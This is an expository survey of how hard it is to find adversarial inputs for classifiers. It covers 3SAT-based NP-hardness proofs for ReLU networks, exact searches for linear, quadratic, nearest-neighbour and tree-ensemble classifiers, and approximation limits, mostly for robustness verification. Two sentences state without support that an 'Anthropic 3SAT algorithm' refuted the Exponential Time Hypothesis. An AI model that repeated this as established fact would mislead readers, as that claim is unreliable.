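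The eight clauses that use x₁, x₂ and x₃ with every possible combination of negations form an unsatisfiable formula. Every assignment violates exactly one clause, so the output never exceeds 7/3. The label switches at 5/2, so the cube contains no fooling input.

Each unit in these networks has at most three inputs, every weight lies between −1 and 1, and a formula with 1,000 clauses needs 4,000 units. The hardness therefore doesn't come from depth or very large weights. An ε of 1/2 is a large change to an image, but the proof also works for smaller ε if the network first replaces each x with 1/2 + (x − 1/2)/(2ε), which stretches a small region around the centre to cover the whole cube. For ε = 8/255, this multiplies the input weights by about 16.

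Soltanalian used language models to help find the proof and look for errors in it, and also tested the formula for the maximum by computer. The tests used 18 random Boolean formulas with 4 to 7 variables and 18 to 47 clauses. For each, a program found the smallest number of violated clauses by trying every assignment, and an exact optimiser separately maximised the network over the cube. The two answers differed by less than $10^{-14}$ each time.

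The proof can also start from NP-hard problems other than 3SAT. For example, Soltanalian uses the problem of splitting people into two groups so that at least t friendships run between the groups. Each person i gets an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the output is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of friends, which takes two ReLU units per pair. The output is convex in each person's value when the others are fixed, so it is highest when that value is 0 or 1. Moving each value in turn to whichever of 0 or 1 gives the higher output therefore turns any point into a split without lowering the output. The label switches at t − 1/2, and the output is 0 at the centre, where every value is 1/2. A fooling input therefore exists exactly when some split has at least t friendships between the groups.

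### How the proof developed

The first published argument is in an appendix to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper about an exact solver for ReLU networks. It concerns a more general problem than the search for fooling inputs. Given a network and a list of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, the problem is to decide whether some input meets them all.

They also translated 3SAT. For each clause their network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the three literal values, and then it adds up the results. If all inputs are 0 or 1, the total equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is satisfied. To exclude in-between values, they added a check on every variable. For a very small number, here called η to keep it apart from the attack distance, the check computes

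ReLU(η − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + η)

and requires the result to lie between 0 and η. Katz and colleagues claimed that this holds only if x is within η of 0 or 1.

It holds for every x from 0 to 1. At x = 1/2 both terms are 0, which is within the permitted range, so the all-grey input passes every check. That input also makes s equal to 3/2 in each clause, so every clause counts as satisfied. As written, the translation produces a "yes" for every formula, so it does not prove that the search is hard.

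Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out the error and fixed it. Their check requires ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 to equal 0. The two ReLU terms add up to |x − 1/2|, so the check passes only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile fixed this error slightly differently in an extended version of their paper. That version still put no limit on the length of a solution, a problem that Sälzer and Lange solved using activation patterns.

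A separate proof by Ruan and colleagues had a similar problem. It used the sign function to treat all negative numbers as "false", but numbers with the same sign can behave differently in a sum. For example, adding 2 makes −1 positive but leaves −3 negative. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the NP-completeness claim, and the later proofs support their view.

They also strengthened the result by showing that a single layer of units is enough. For n variables, their one-layer network computes the sum of |x − 1/2| over all variables, minus the sum of ReLU(1 − s) over all clauses. The first sum reaches its maximum, n/2, only if every variable is 0 or 1. The second sum is 0 only if every s is at least 1. The output is therefore n/2 only if the input is a satisfying assignment.

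Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network needs only two units per variable and one per clause, but its output can never exceed n/2, where n is the number of variables, so every solution gives an output exactly at the threshold. Soltanalian's network leaves a margin of 1/6 on either side of its threshold. The difference arises because Soltanalian's network penalizes a value between 0 and 1 once for every clause in which the variable occurs, while Sälzer and Lange's penalizes it once per variable. With a single penalty, rounding can lower the output. For the clauses (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄ or x₅), the output of Sälzer and Lange's network is 0.9 if x₁ is 0.4 and the other variables are 0, but rounding x₁ down to 0 reduces it to 0.5.

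None of this yet showed that the search for fooling inputs is hard, because a special case of an NP-hard problem may be easy. Katz and colleagues allowed any list of linear conditions, including separate limits on many outputs at once, whereas a fooling input has to satisfy conditions of a very particular kind.

Marro and Lombardi proved the version for attacks in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, where they also proved that training a network to be robust is harder still. They introduced the setting used above, with the centre of the cube as the original input and ε = 1/2. Their network converts each value to true if it is above 1/2 and false otherwise, using a step built from two ReLU units, and then evaluates the formula. It returns label 1 if the formula is true and the input is not exactly the centre. Without the second condition, the centre could have label 1, because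 it counts as "all false", which satisfies some formulas. The search would then be for an assignment that violates the formula.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 at a single point. The step in Marro and Lombardi's network rises over the gap μ between neighbouring input values, so their proof requires inputs of fixed precision. Soltanalian's proof uses a network without steps, so it also covers real-valued inputs.

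Steps do have an advantage for other norms. In the ℓ2 norm, the corners of a cube with 3,072 dimensions are about 28 from the centre, far outside a region of radius ε = 1/2. But a network whose output depends only on which side of 1/2 each value is on can work without inputs at the corners, so Marro and Lombardi instead move every value slightly up or down from 1/2. All 3,072 values can each move by about 0.009 before the ℓ2 distance reaches 1/2.

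### Finding an input by asking yes-or-no questions

NP-hardness usually refers to decision problems. The translation above shows that finding a fooling input is also hard, because any such input can be rounded to a satisfying assignment. Conversely, a program that only decides whether a fooling input exists can be used to find one by repeatedly halving the allowed region.

For the colour image with ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 brightness values has 17 options. Five questions are enough to settle each value, leaving at most nine options, then five, three, two and one. After an initial question to confirm that a fooling input exists, the whole image therefore takes at most 5 × 3,072 = 15,360 more questions, or a little over four hours at one second per question.

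There is a catch, since the deciding program accepts only instances of the form (f, x, ε), in which every value can move equally far up and down. After a single cut, the region is a lopsided box that may not even contain x. A small addition to the network solves this. If the search has narrowed a value to the range from a to b, two ReLU units can force any z into that range:

a + ReLU(z − a) − ReLU(z − b)

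This equals a when z is below a, z when z is inside the range, and b when z is above b. Placing such a pair in front of f for each of the 3,072 values gives a new network, f′. As x′ moves through the original allowed region, the values that reach f cover exactly the smaller box. The search can then submit (f′, x, ε) as an ordinary instance, unless f′ and f give x different labels. In that case, the clipped version of x is already a fooling input, and the search can stop.

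For real-valued pixels, halving never narrows a range to a single number, so the search determines which units of the network are on instead. It first checks whether there is a fooling input for which the first unit is on. If not, there must be one for which it is off. The search then keeps the first unit fixed and checks the second in the same way, and so on. Each of these questions is in NP, because an activation pattern is a short proof of a "yes" answer. The search can therefore translate each question into a 3SAT formula, and then into a network that has a fooling input exactly when the answer is yes. After k questions for a network with k units, the search has a complete activation pattern, and solving one linear program for each wrong label then produces the fooling input.

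The search for fooling inputs is therefore in FP exactly when P = NP. The translation from 3SAT shows that P = NP if the search is in FP, and the questions above give the converse.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). If they are right, the search is in FNP but not in FP. The reduction alone can't prove that the search is outside FP, because it only ties the difficulty of one problem to that of another. Fortnow writes in his December post on Computational Complexity that an unconditional proof would have to rule out every fast algorithm for a problem such as finding large groups of mutual friends, including any neural network that could solve it quickly, whatever its weights.

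### Networks that nobody trained

All the networks in these proofs are built by hand from formulas. The original input is a uniform grey image, and the "yes" label means only that the pixels encode a solution to a logic puzzle. Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks "without considering how likely they are to arise in natural settings".

Sälzer and Lange tested whether hardness depends on special weights that training would never produce. They showed that their general problem, with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, remains NP-hard even for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: 0, any one negative fraction and any one positive fraction. Their construction uses eight layers and two inputs per variable. They conclude that practical networks easily meet the requirements for hardness.

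A worst-case proof shows that some instances of the search problem are hard. To show that trained networks are hard to attack, one would also have to show that training tends to produce those instances.

Marro and Lombardi argue that their theorem may have some practical relevance because neural networks can learn functions as complicated as logic formulas. But the theorem covers only whether a network can represent such a function, not whether it would learn one from photographs of cats and dogs. They add that a theorem about average difficulty would need assumptions about the training data, and that such proofs are still very hard to obtain outside a few special cases. Soltanalian likewise does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, and allows that training might leave margins that make verification easier.

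Katz and colleagues, who gave the first NP-completeness argument, also found evidence that trained networks can be easier than the worst case. They used their solver to prove several properties of networks trained to help drones avoid collisions, even though each network had 300 ReLU units and so up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns.

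## Classifiers whose fooling inputs can be found efficiently

Unless P = NP, no fast search works for every ReLU network, but many classifiers are much simpler. Most of the fast methods below rely on the classifier dividing the input space into pieces. A program goes through the pieces one by one and computes the point in each that is nearest the original input, which is easy to do. The difficulty of the search then depends mainly on how quickly the number of pieces grows with the size of the classifier.

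### A formula for linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and chooses its label by the sign of the total, w·x + b. Changing the input by δ moves this score by w·δ. How far a change of size r can move the score depends on the norm:

- In the ℓ∞ norm, the best change moves every value by r in the direction given by the sign of its weight. This shifts the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights.
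- In the ℓ2 norm, the best change points along w and shifts the score by r times the length of w.
- In the ℓ1 norm, the best change spends all of r on the value with the largest weight.

In each case the largest shift is r‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the "dual norm" of w. The label changes where the score crosses 0, so the distance from x to the boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

For w = (3, −4), b = 0.5 and x = (1, 0), the score is 3.5.

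| Norm of the change | ‖w‖\* | Distance | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.7 | (0.58, 0.56) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 0.875 | (1, 0.875) |

A fooling input exists whenever ε exceeds the distance to the decision boundary, and a tiny step past the nearest boundary point produces one. The search takes one pass over the weights.

The formula also shows why many small changes add up. If each of 3,072 weights has size 0.01, no single pixel matters much, but moving every pixel by 8/255 can shift the score by about 0.96.

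With more than two labels, the program applies the formula to the difference between the original label's score and each rival's, and keeps the smallest distance. It does not check whether a third label has the top score at the point it finds. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove that the smallest distance is still correct for any continuous classifier, as long as the original input has a single top label.

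### Many linear classifiers at once

Some defenders keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each input. The attacker then wants a single change that fools as many of them as possible, weighted by how often the defender uses each. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, analysed this problem for linear classifiers and the ℓ2 norm. With n two-label classifiers, there are up to $2^n$ combinations of answers, and the inputs that produce any one combination form a convex, flat-sided region. Finding the point in a region nearest to the original input is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the number of classifiers is constant, the attacker can therefore check every region in polynomial time; five classifiers, for example, give at most 32 regions. Perdomo and Singer prove that the problem is NP-complete if the number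 of classifiers can grow with the instance.

The hard part is choosing which classifiers to leave unfooled. If some allowed change fools every classifier, the attacker can find it by minimising a sum of penalties, one per classifier. Each penalty is 0 once its classifier is fooled and otherwise grows in proportion to that classifier's score. The sum is convex, so small downhill steps cannot get stuck short of the minimum, and Perdomo and Singer show that about ε²/δ² steps bring the sum within δ of it.

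A neural network with a hidden layer also combines many linear classifiers, and the search becomes hard there too. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied inputs made of yes-or-no features and asked whether flipping at most k features can change the label. For a perceptron, which is a single linear classifier, a program can compute how far each flip moves the score towards the other label, then make the k flips that move it furthest. For networks with several layers, this question is NP-complete.

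### Quadratic boundaries

A degree-2 polynomial classifier also uses products of two input values, so its score is x·Ax + b·x + c for some symmetric matrix A. Whether a fooling input is easy to find depends on the norm used to measure the change to the input.

In the ℓ2 norm it is easy. At the boundary point x′ nearest to x, the line from x to x′ meets the boundary at a right angle, which means that x′ − x = −λ(2Ax′ + b) for some number λ. Rotating the coordinates makes A diagonal, with entries aᵢ, and leaves ℓ2 distances unchanged. Each coordinate then depends on λ alone:

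x′ᵢ = (xᵢ − λbᵢ) / (1 + 2λaᵢ)

Substituting these into the equation for the boundary gives a polynomial in the unknown λ of degree at most 2d, where d is the number of inputs. A program separately checks the case in which a denominator is 0, then finds the polynomial's real roots and keeps the one that gives the nearest point.

The same approach needs much more computation at higher degrees. Alexandr and colleagues compute exact distances for polynomial networks by finding every solution, real or complex, of a system of d + 1 equations. For a score of degree 3, the standard bound on the number of solutions is $3^{d+1}$, which is 177,147 for ten inputs and far too many to compute for an image.

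In the ℓ∞ norm, the search is hard even for degree 2. Soltanalian used a ReLU network to encode the problem of splitting people into two groups with at least t friendships between them. A quadratic score can encode the same problem by adding up (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs of friends, with every x between 0 and 1. As in the network, the maximum is at a corner of the cube, where each x is 0 or 1 and the score equals the number of friendships between the groups. An exact search would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

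Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, get around this by letting the search go beyond a given distance δ. Their polynomial-time algorithm either proves that no fooling input lies within δ or finds one within O(√log d) · δ, where d is the number of input values. It replaces each unknown number with a vector, which turns the task into a convex problem called a semidefinite program, and then randomly rounds the vectors back to numbers. Rounding can lose a factor of about log d in the quadratic score. A quadratic form grows with the square of the distance, so increasing the distance by a factor of √log d offsets this loss. For 3,072 pixels, √log d is about 2.8, and the bound multiplies this by a constant.

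### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. An input x′ is closer to example p than to example q when ‖x′ − p‖² < ‖x′ − q‖². The squared terms in x′ cancel, so the inequality is linear in x′. The inputs that take their label from p therefore form a flat-sided region with at most one side for each of the other examples.

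To find the nearest fooling input, a program goes through the examples whose label differs from x's and computes the point closest to x in each example's region. This takes one quadratic program per example in the ℓ2 norm, or one linear program in the ℓ∞ norm. The search takes polynomial time, though it is slow with 50,000 stored images. If the classifier takes a vote among the k nearest examples, the program can go through every possible set of k neighbours. The number of sets grows like the k-th power of the number of examples, so this search takes polynomial time only when k is fixed.

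### One decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether pixel 7 is at most 0.5, and the results lead down to a leaf, which holds a label. Each test limits the range of one input value, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes the distance from x to the box of every leaf with a different label and keeps the smallest.

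For example, suppose a tree first tests whether x₁ ≤ 0.5. If so, it returns "cat" when x₂ ≤ 0.7 and "dog" otherwise. If not, it returns "cat" when x₂ ≤ 0.2 and "dog" otherwise. The input (0.4, 0.1) gets the label "cat". An attacker can reach the "dog" leaf on the first branch by raising x₂ by just over 0.6, or the one on the second branch by raising both values by just over 0.1. The nearest fooling input is therefore about 0.1 away in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.14 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.2 in the ℓ1 norm.

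Computing each distance from scratch takes O(nd) steps for a tree with n nodes and d inputs. But each question changes only one side of the box, so a program that walks down the tree can update the distance in constant time. Chen and colleagues used this to reach O(n) for the ℓ∞ norm, and *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to the other ℓp norms.

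A decision tree's output is constant within each box of the input space and changes only at the edges, so the gradient is zero inside every box and can't guide an attack. Exact search for a fooling input is still among the fastest known for any classifier.

### Ensembles of trees

Practitioners rarely use one tree alone. A random forest takes a vote among many trees, and a boosted ensemble adds up a number from each. Each tree is still easy to fool separately, but the changes that fool different trees may conflict. In an example from Calzavara and colleagues, a feature has the value 11 and the attacker can change it by up to 2. Fooling one tree requires a value of at most 10 and fooling another requires a value above 12, so the attacker can fool either tree but not both.

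*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that such conflicts make the search NP-complete. The proof is a reduction from 3SAT, simpler than the ones for ReLU networks. For a formula with m clauses, it builds one tree per clause. Each tree tests its clause's three variables, treating a value above 0.5 as true, and outputs −m if the clause is false and 1 otherwise. The sum is m for a satisfying assignment and at most −1 for any other. If the original input violates a clause and the allowed region is the whole cube, the fooling inputs are exactly those that encode satisfying assignments. Values between 0 and 1 need no special treatment here because the tests in the trees already round them.

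A more precise count shows which ensembles remain easy. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and a combination of leaves is possible only if their boxes share a point. Boxes have a convenient property: if every two of them overlap, they all have a point in common. Chen and colleagues use this to build up the possible combinations one tree at a time. For K trees with at most n leaves each, they give a running time of

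min{O($n^K$), O($(2Kn)^d$)}

Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations of leaves, and ten have about $10^{18}$. But if those ten trees use only two features, the second expression is about 1.6 million. The search therefore takes polynomial time if either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed.

Making the trees very shallow makes the search efficient only in some norms. In an ensemble of trees that each test one feature, the score is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can choose the best value for every feature independently. In the ℓ0 "norm", which counts how many features change, the attacker picks the features with the most to gain. Both searches take linear time, but *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves the problem NP-complete for every p strictly between 0 and infinity. In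 those norms, each feature change uses up some of the allowed perturbation, and the attacker must choose the changes that shift the score most within that limit. This is the knapsack problem, an NP-complete problem about packing the most valuable items under a weight limit.

### Ensembles designed to be checked

Calzavara and colleagues proposed training only ensembles for which the search is easy. In these "large-spread" ensembles, any two thresholds that different trees apply to the same feature are more than 2ε apart. A change of at most ε can therefore move a feature across a threshold in only one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and never conflict.

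For a majority vote among m trees, with m odd, the search has three steps:

1. Find the smallest change that fools each tree on its own.
2. Sort these changes by size and take the (m + 1)/2 smallest, which are enough to win the vote.
3. Combine their sizes and compare the result with ε. The combined size is the largest of them in the ℓ∞ norm, their sum in the ℓ1 norm, and the square root of the sum of their squares in the ℓ2 norm.

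If three trees require changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, fooling two of them takes a change of 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.3 in the ℓ1 norm and about 0.22 in the ℓ2 norm. The whole computation takes O(N + m log m) time for an ensemble with N nodes and m trees.

Training such an ensemble is harder than finding inputs that fool it. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees violated the large-spread condition, because different trees often learned the same thresholds for the same important features. Their training program therefore picks trees with few violations between them and moves the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts.

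They compared the results with ordinary random forests of the same size, measuring robustness as the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that no allowed change can fool. The cost in accuracy depended heavily on the data. With 101 trees and ε = 0.015 in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
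| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Malware | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The ± marks inputs that the exact solver for ordinary forests could not resolve in the time allowed. Misclassifying an extra tenth of unaltered files is a serious drawback in malware detection. The design is also specific to one value of ε. An attacker who can make larger changes may cross thresholds in two trees at once, and the fast method then no longer applies.

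Boosted ensembles complicate the search because each tree adds a score to a total instead of casting a right or wrong vote. Reaching one leaf may take a small change to the input but barely affect the total, while reaching another takes a larger change and affects it a lot. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that large spread still gives a polynomial-time search in the ℓ∞ norm, where the attacker can take the best reachable leaf in every tree. In other norms, such as ℓ1 and ℓ2, the changes needed to reach the leaves count toward one shared limit, as in the knapsack problem, and the search is NP-hard even with large spread. There is still a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, which is fast as long as the numbers have few digits, and the paper reports that it performs very well in practice.

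### ReLU networks with few inputs or few units

A ReLU network is linear on each piece of its input space, and there can be far fewer pieces than on-off patterns of its units. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat surface (a line if there are two inputs). Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) note in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* that m such surfaces divide a d-dimensional space into at most O($m^d$) cells. With 300 units and two inputs, there are at most 45,151 cells, compared with $2^{300}$ patterns. An algorithm can search for a fooling input by listing the cells and solving one linear program per wrong label in each.

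In a deeper network, each layer cuts up the cells made by the layer before it. Inside one cell of the first layer, the second layer's units are linear functions of the input, so they cut the cell into at most O($n^d$) smaller ones, where n is the number of units per layer and d is the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a total time of O($n^{hd}$) for h hidden layers, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the instance. This is polynomial if d and h are fixed, but it can still be too slow to use. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues tested have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the bound on the number of cells is about $50^{30}$, or $10^{51}$.

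If the network has few units, the number of inputs hardly matters. For k = 20 units, trying every on-off pattern takes about a million linear programs per wrong label, whether the input has ten values or 3,072. The search is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of units, meaning that its running time is some function of k times a fixed power of the instance size. The bound based on the number of inputs, d, instead has d in the exponent, so each extra input raises the power.

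In 2025, Froese and colleagues proved that the search is W[1]-hard with respect to d, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can make it fixed-parameter tractable in d as well. Their reduction starts from the problem of choosing one person from each of k teams so that everyone chosen is friends with everyone else. The network has one hidden layer and k inputs, one per team, however many people there are. Each person gets a number, chosen so that the sum of any two people's numbers identifies the pair. For example, if one team has the numbers 1 and 2 and another has 4 and 8, the possible sums are 5, 6, 9 and 10, one for each pair.

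The network sums two kinds of spikes, each built from three ReLU units. One kind rises to 1 when a team's input equals the number of one of its members. The other rises to 1 when two teams' inputs add up to the sum of two friends' numbers. The output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2 if a suitable group exists and otherwise stays at least 1 lower. A search that was fixed-parameter tractable in d would therefore find such groups in time f(k) times a fixed power of the number of people, which nobody knows how to do.

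Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Froese and colleagues also derived a sharper result, that no algorithm can reduce the exponent from order d to anything that grows more slowly than d. This would make listing the cells essentially the best possible method. But Anthropic's 3SAT algorithm refuted the hypothesis the following year, so the lower bound is no longer supported. The W[1]-hardness proof is a reduction that does not depend on the hypothesis.

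Restricting the allowed region does not help in general, since Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved that verification remains coNP-hard for essentially any kind of region that contains a ball. Restricting the weights can help, though sometimes in only one direction. If all weights after the first layer are at least 0, the output is a convex function of the input. One linear program can then find an input that lowers the output below a threshold, but finding one that raises it above a threshold is NP-hard, because the ReLU network for splitting people into two groups has such weights.

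The table collects the results for exact search.

| Classifier | Complexity of the search | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One pass over the weights | Dual-norm formula |
| Fixed number of linear classifiers, ℓ2 | Polynomial | Perdomo and Singer |
| Growing number of linear classifiers, ℓ2 | NP-complete | Perdomo and Singer |
| Perceptron, yes-or-no features | Polynomial | Barceló and colleagues |
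| Multilayer network, yes-or-no features | NP-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| Degree-2 polynomial, ℓ2 | Polynomial | Derivation above |
| Degree-2 polynomial, ℓ∞ | NP-hard, but polynomial with a gap of O(√log d) | Awasthi and colleagues for the gap |
| Nearest neighbour | One convex program per stored example | Derivation above |
| One tree with n nodes | O(n) | Chen and colleagues |
| K trees with n leaves each, ℓ∞ | min{O($n^K$), O($(2Kn)^d$)} | Chen and colleagues |
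| Any number of trees | NP-complete | Kantchelian and colleagues |
| Large-spread ensemble, majority vote | O(N + m log m) | Calzavara and colleagues |
| Large-spread ensemble, boosted | Polynomial in ℓ∞, NP-hard in ℓ1 and ℓ2 | Calzavara and colleagues |
| ReLU network, few units | $2^k$ times a polynomial | Listing on-off patterns |
| ReLU network, few inputs | O($n^{hd}$) times a polynomial, W[1]-hard in d | Froese and colleagues |

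### The same search for attack and defence

A fast exact search is useful to both attackers and defenders because it either finds a fooling input within ε of a given input or proves that the classifier is safe there. This is why Calzavara and colleagues wanted the search to be easy. Their program checked the large-spread classifier for handwritten digits on its whole test set in 129 seconds, while the solver for the ordinary forest left 166 images undecided with a limit of ten minutes per image.

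How hard a fooling input is to find is also separate from how close it is to the original. Kantchelian and colleagues measured the smallest change that fools various classifiers of handwritten digits. Tree ensembles were consistently the easiest to fool. They needed smaller changes than linear classifiers, even though the search is NP-complete for tree ensembles and a formula gives the answer for linear classifiers. Kantchelian and colleagues then used a faster, approximate version of their attack as a defence, generating more than 11 million altered digits while training a boosted ensemble. The resulting model was the hardest to fool of all those they tested, with no loss of accuracy.

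## Accepting an approximate or a local solution

Fast exact searches exist only for restricted kinds of classifiers. For ReLU networks in general, an attacker could settle for one of three weaker goals:

- a fooling input that is nearly the closest one to the original;
- a point in the allowed region where the classifier's error score is nearly as high as it can be;
- a point where no small step raises the error score.

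The error score is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the original label, so any point where it is above 0 is a fooling input. Many NP-hard problems become easier when an approximate solution is enough. For example, nobody knows a fast way to split people into two groups that separates as many friendships as possible, but assigning each person by a coin flip separates half of all friendships on average.

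### Nearly the closest fooling input

Let r be the distance from the original input to the nearest fooling input. An algorithm has approximation ratio α if it always finds a fooling input at distance αr or less. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n in the ℓ1 norm, where n is the number of neurons in the network and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to 0 as n grows.

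The proof is a reduction from the set cover problem. For example, a travel agency needs staff who between them speak n languages, and wants to hire as few of its d candidates as possible. Repeatedly hiring whoever adds the most new languages gives a team at most about ln n times as large as necessary. Earlier theorists had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better ratio unless P = NP.

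The network has one input per candidate, and the original input is 0 for everyone. It computes its output in three stages:

1. It turns each input u into the value −ReLU(1/d − u) + ReLU(u − 1 + 1/d). This rises from −1/d to 0 as u goes from 0 to 1/d, stays at 0 until u reaches 1 − 1/d, and then rises to 1/d at u = 1.
2. For each language, it takes the largest of these values among the candidates who speak it.
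3. It outputs the smallest result over all languages.

ReLU units can compute the last two stages because max(a, b) equals b + ReLU(a − b). The label changes when the output is above 0, which happens only if every language has a speaker whose input is above 1 − 1/d.

For example, let candidate A speak French and German, B Polish and Thai, C German and Polish, and D only French.

| Inputs (A, B, C, D) | ℓ1 distance | Output | Fooling input? |
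|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | −1/4 | no |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | −1/4 | no, nobody speaks Thai |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 2 | 0 | no |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 0.05 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1/4 | yes |

The flat stretch in the middle of the first stage stops an attacker from succeeding by setting every candidate's input to 1/2. In any fooling input, the candidates whose inputs are above 1 − 1/d form a full team, and each of them adds more than 1 − 1/d to the ℓ1 distance. If the smallest full team has k members, the nearest fooling inputs therefore lie just beyond a distance of (1 − 1/d)k. A fooling input at most α times as far away as the nearest ones gives a team at most α times as large as necessary, so a good approximation of the distance would also give a good approximation of set cover.

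Weng and colleagues state the bound for a network with n units, but in their proof n is the number of elements to cover (here, languages). The network needs more than n units to compute the maxima and minima. If n instead counts units, the proof therefore gives a constant fraction of ln n, and that fraction may be less than one.

The bound also applies to a program that estimates r without finding a fooling input. If the program always returns a number between r/α and r, multiplying that number by α gives a result between r and αr. On small trained networks, by contrast, Weng and colleagues' fast lower bounds came within a factor of two or three of the exact distance. Weng and colleagues also derived a lower bound on running time, but it assumed the now-refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis.

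A logarithm grows slowly. For n = 1,000,000, ln n is only 13.8, so this theorem alone would allow a fast algorithm that always comes within a factor of 20 on networks of that size. A construction by Wurm leads to a much stronger bound. It translates a 3SAT formula into a ReLU network that outputs 0 at every input if the formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 if it is satisfiable. On a uniform grey image, where every value is 1/2, the output is 0 for every formula. Two changes make the distance to the nearest fooling input depend on the formula:

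- Multiply each x − 1/2 by a large number K before the network processes it. In the ℓ∞ norm, any satisfying assignment now gives a fooling input at distance 1/(2K) from the grey image.
- Add ReLU(x₁ − 0.9) to the output. This creates fooling inputs for every formula, but they are more than 0.4 away.

An algorithm with a ratio below 0.8K could tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. Since K can be $10^{100}$, which takes only 101 digits to write, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a ratio of $10^{99}$ unless P = NP.

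Such ratios can't occur for images with 256 brightness levels. In the ℓ∞ norm, two different images are between 1 and 255 levels apart, so any image with another label is at most 255 times as far away as the closest fooling input.

### Nearly the highest error score

The 3SAT reduction with four units per clause doesn't rule out a good approximation of the highest score. For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and may be (m − 1)/3 if it isn't. With 1,000 clauses, these two values differ by 0.1%, so an algorithm that guaranteed only 99% of the maximum could not tell the two cases apart.

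Ruling out such an algorithm requires gap hardness, meaning that it is NP-hard even to distinguish instances with a perfect solution from instances where every solution is much worse. The main tool is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, which shows how to convert a formula into a list of tests that each read only a fixed number of bits of a proposed proof. If the formula is satisfiable, some proof passes every test, and if it is unsatisfiable, every proof fails at least half of them, even when some assignment satisfies all but one of the formula's clauses.

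Håstad sharpened this for 3SAT in 2001, showing that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. Soltanalian combines this result with the four-unit network, whose maximum for m clauses is then either m/3 or at most 90% of that. With 1,000 clauses, the maximum is about 333 in the first case and at most 300 in the second. If the label switches halfway between these values, the best fooling input exceeds the threshold by m/60, or about 17, compared with 1/6 in the original reduction. Because of this wider margin, the problem stays hard when the weights contain random noise.

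Håstad's theorem holds for any fraction above 7/8, and that threshold can't be lowered. A clause with three different variables is false only if all three of its literals are false, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. For these networks, a fast algorithm can therefore reach 7/8 of the highest score, but none can guarantee more unless P = NP. If the label switches at 95% of the highest score, reaching 7/8 isn't enough to fool the classifier.

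Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved a stronger-looking result for networks with one hidden layer. They gave each friendship a weight, which may be negative, and built a network that adds up the weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of friends. For three people, the output might be

2|a − b| − |b − c| − 3|a − c|

At (0, 1, 0) the output is 1, the total weight of the friendships between b and the other two. If the friendship between b and c has weight −2 instead of −1, no split has a positive total and the maximum output is 0. Deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-complete.

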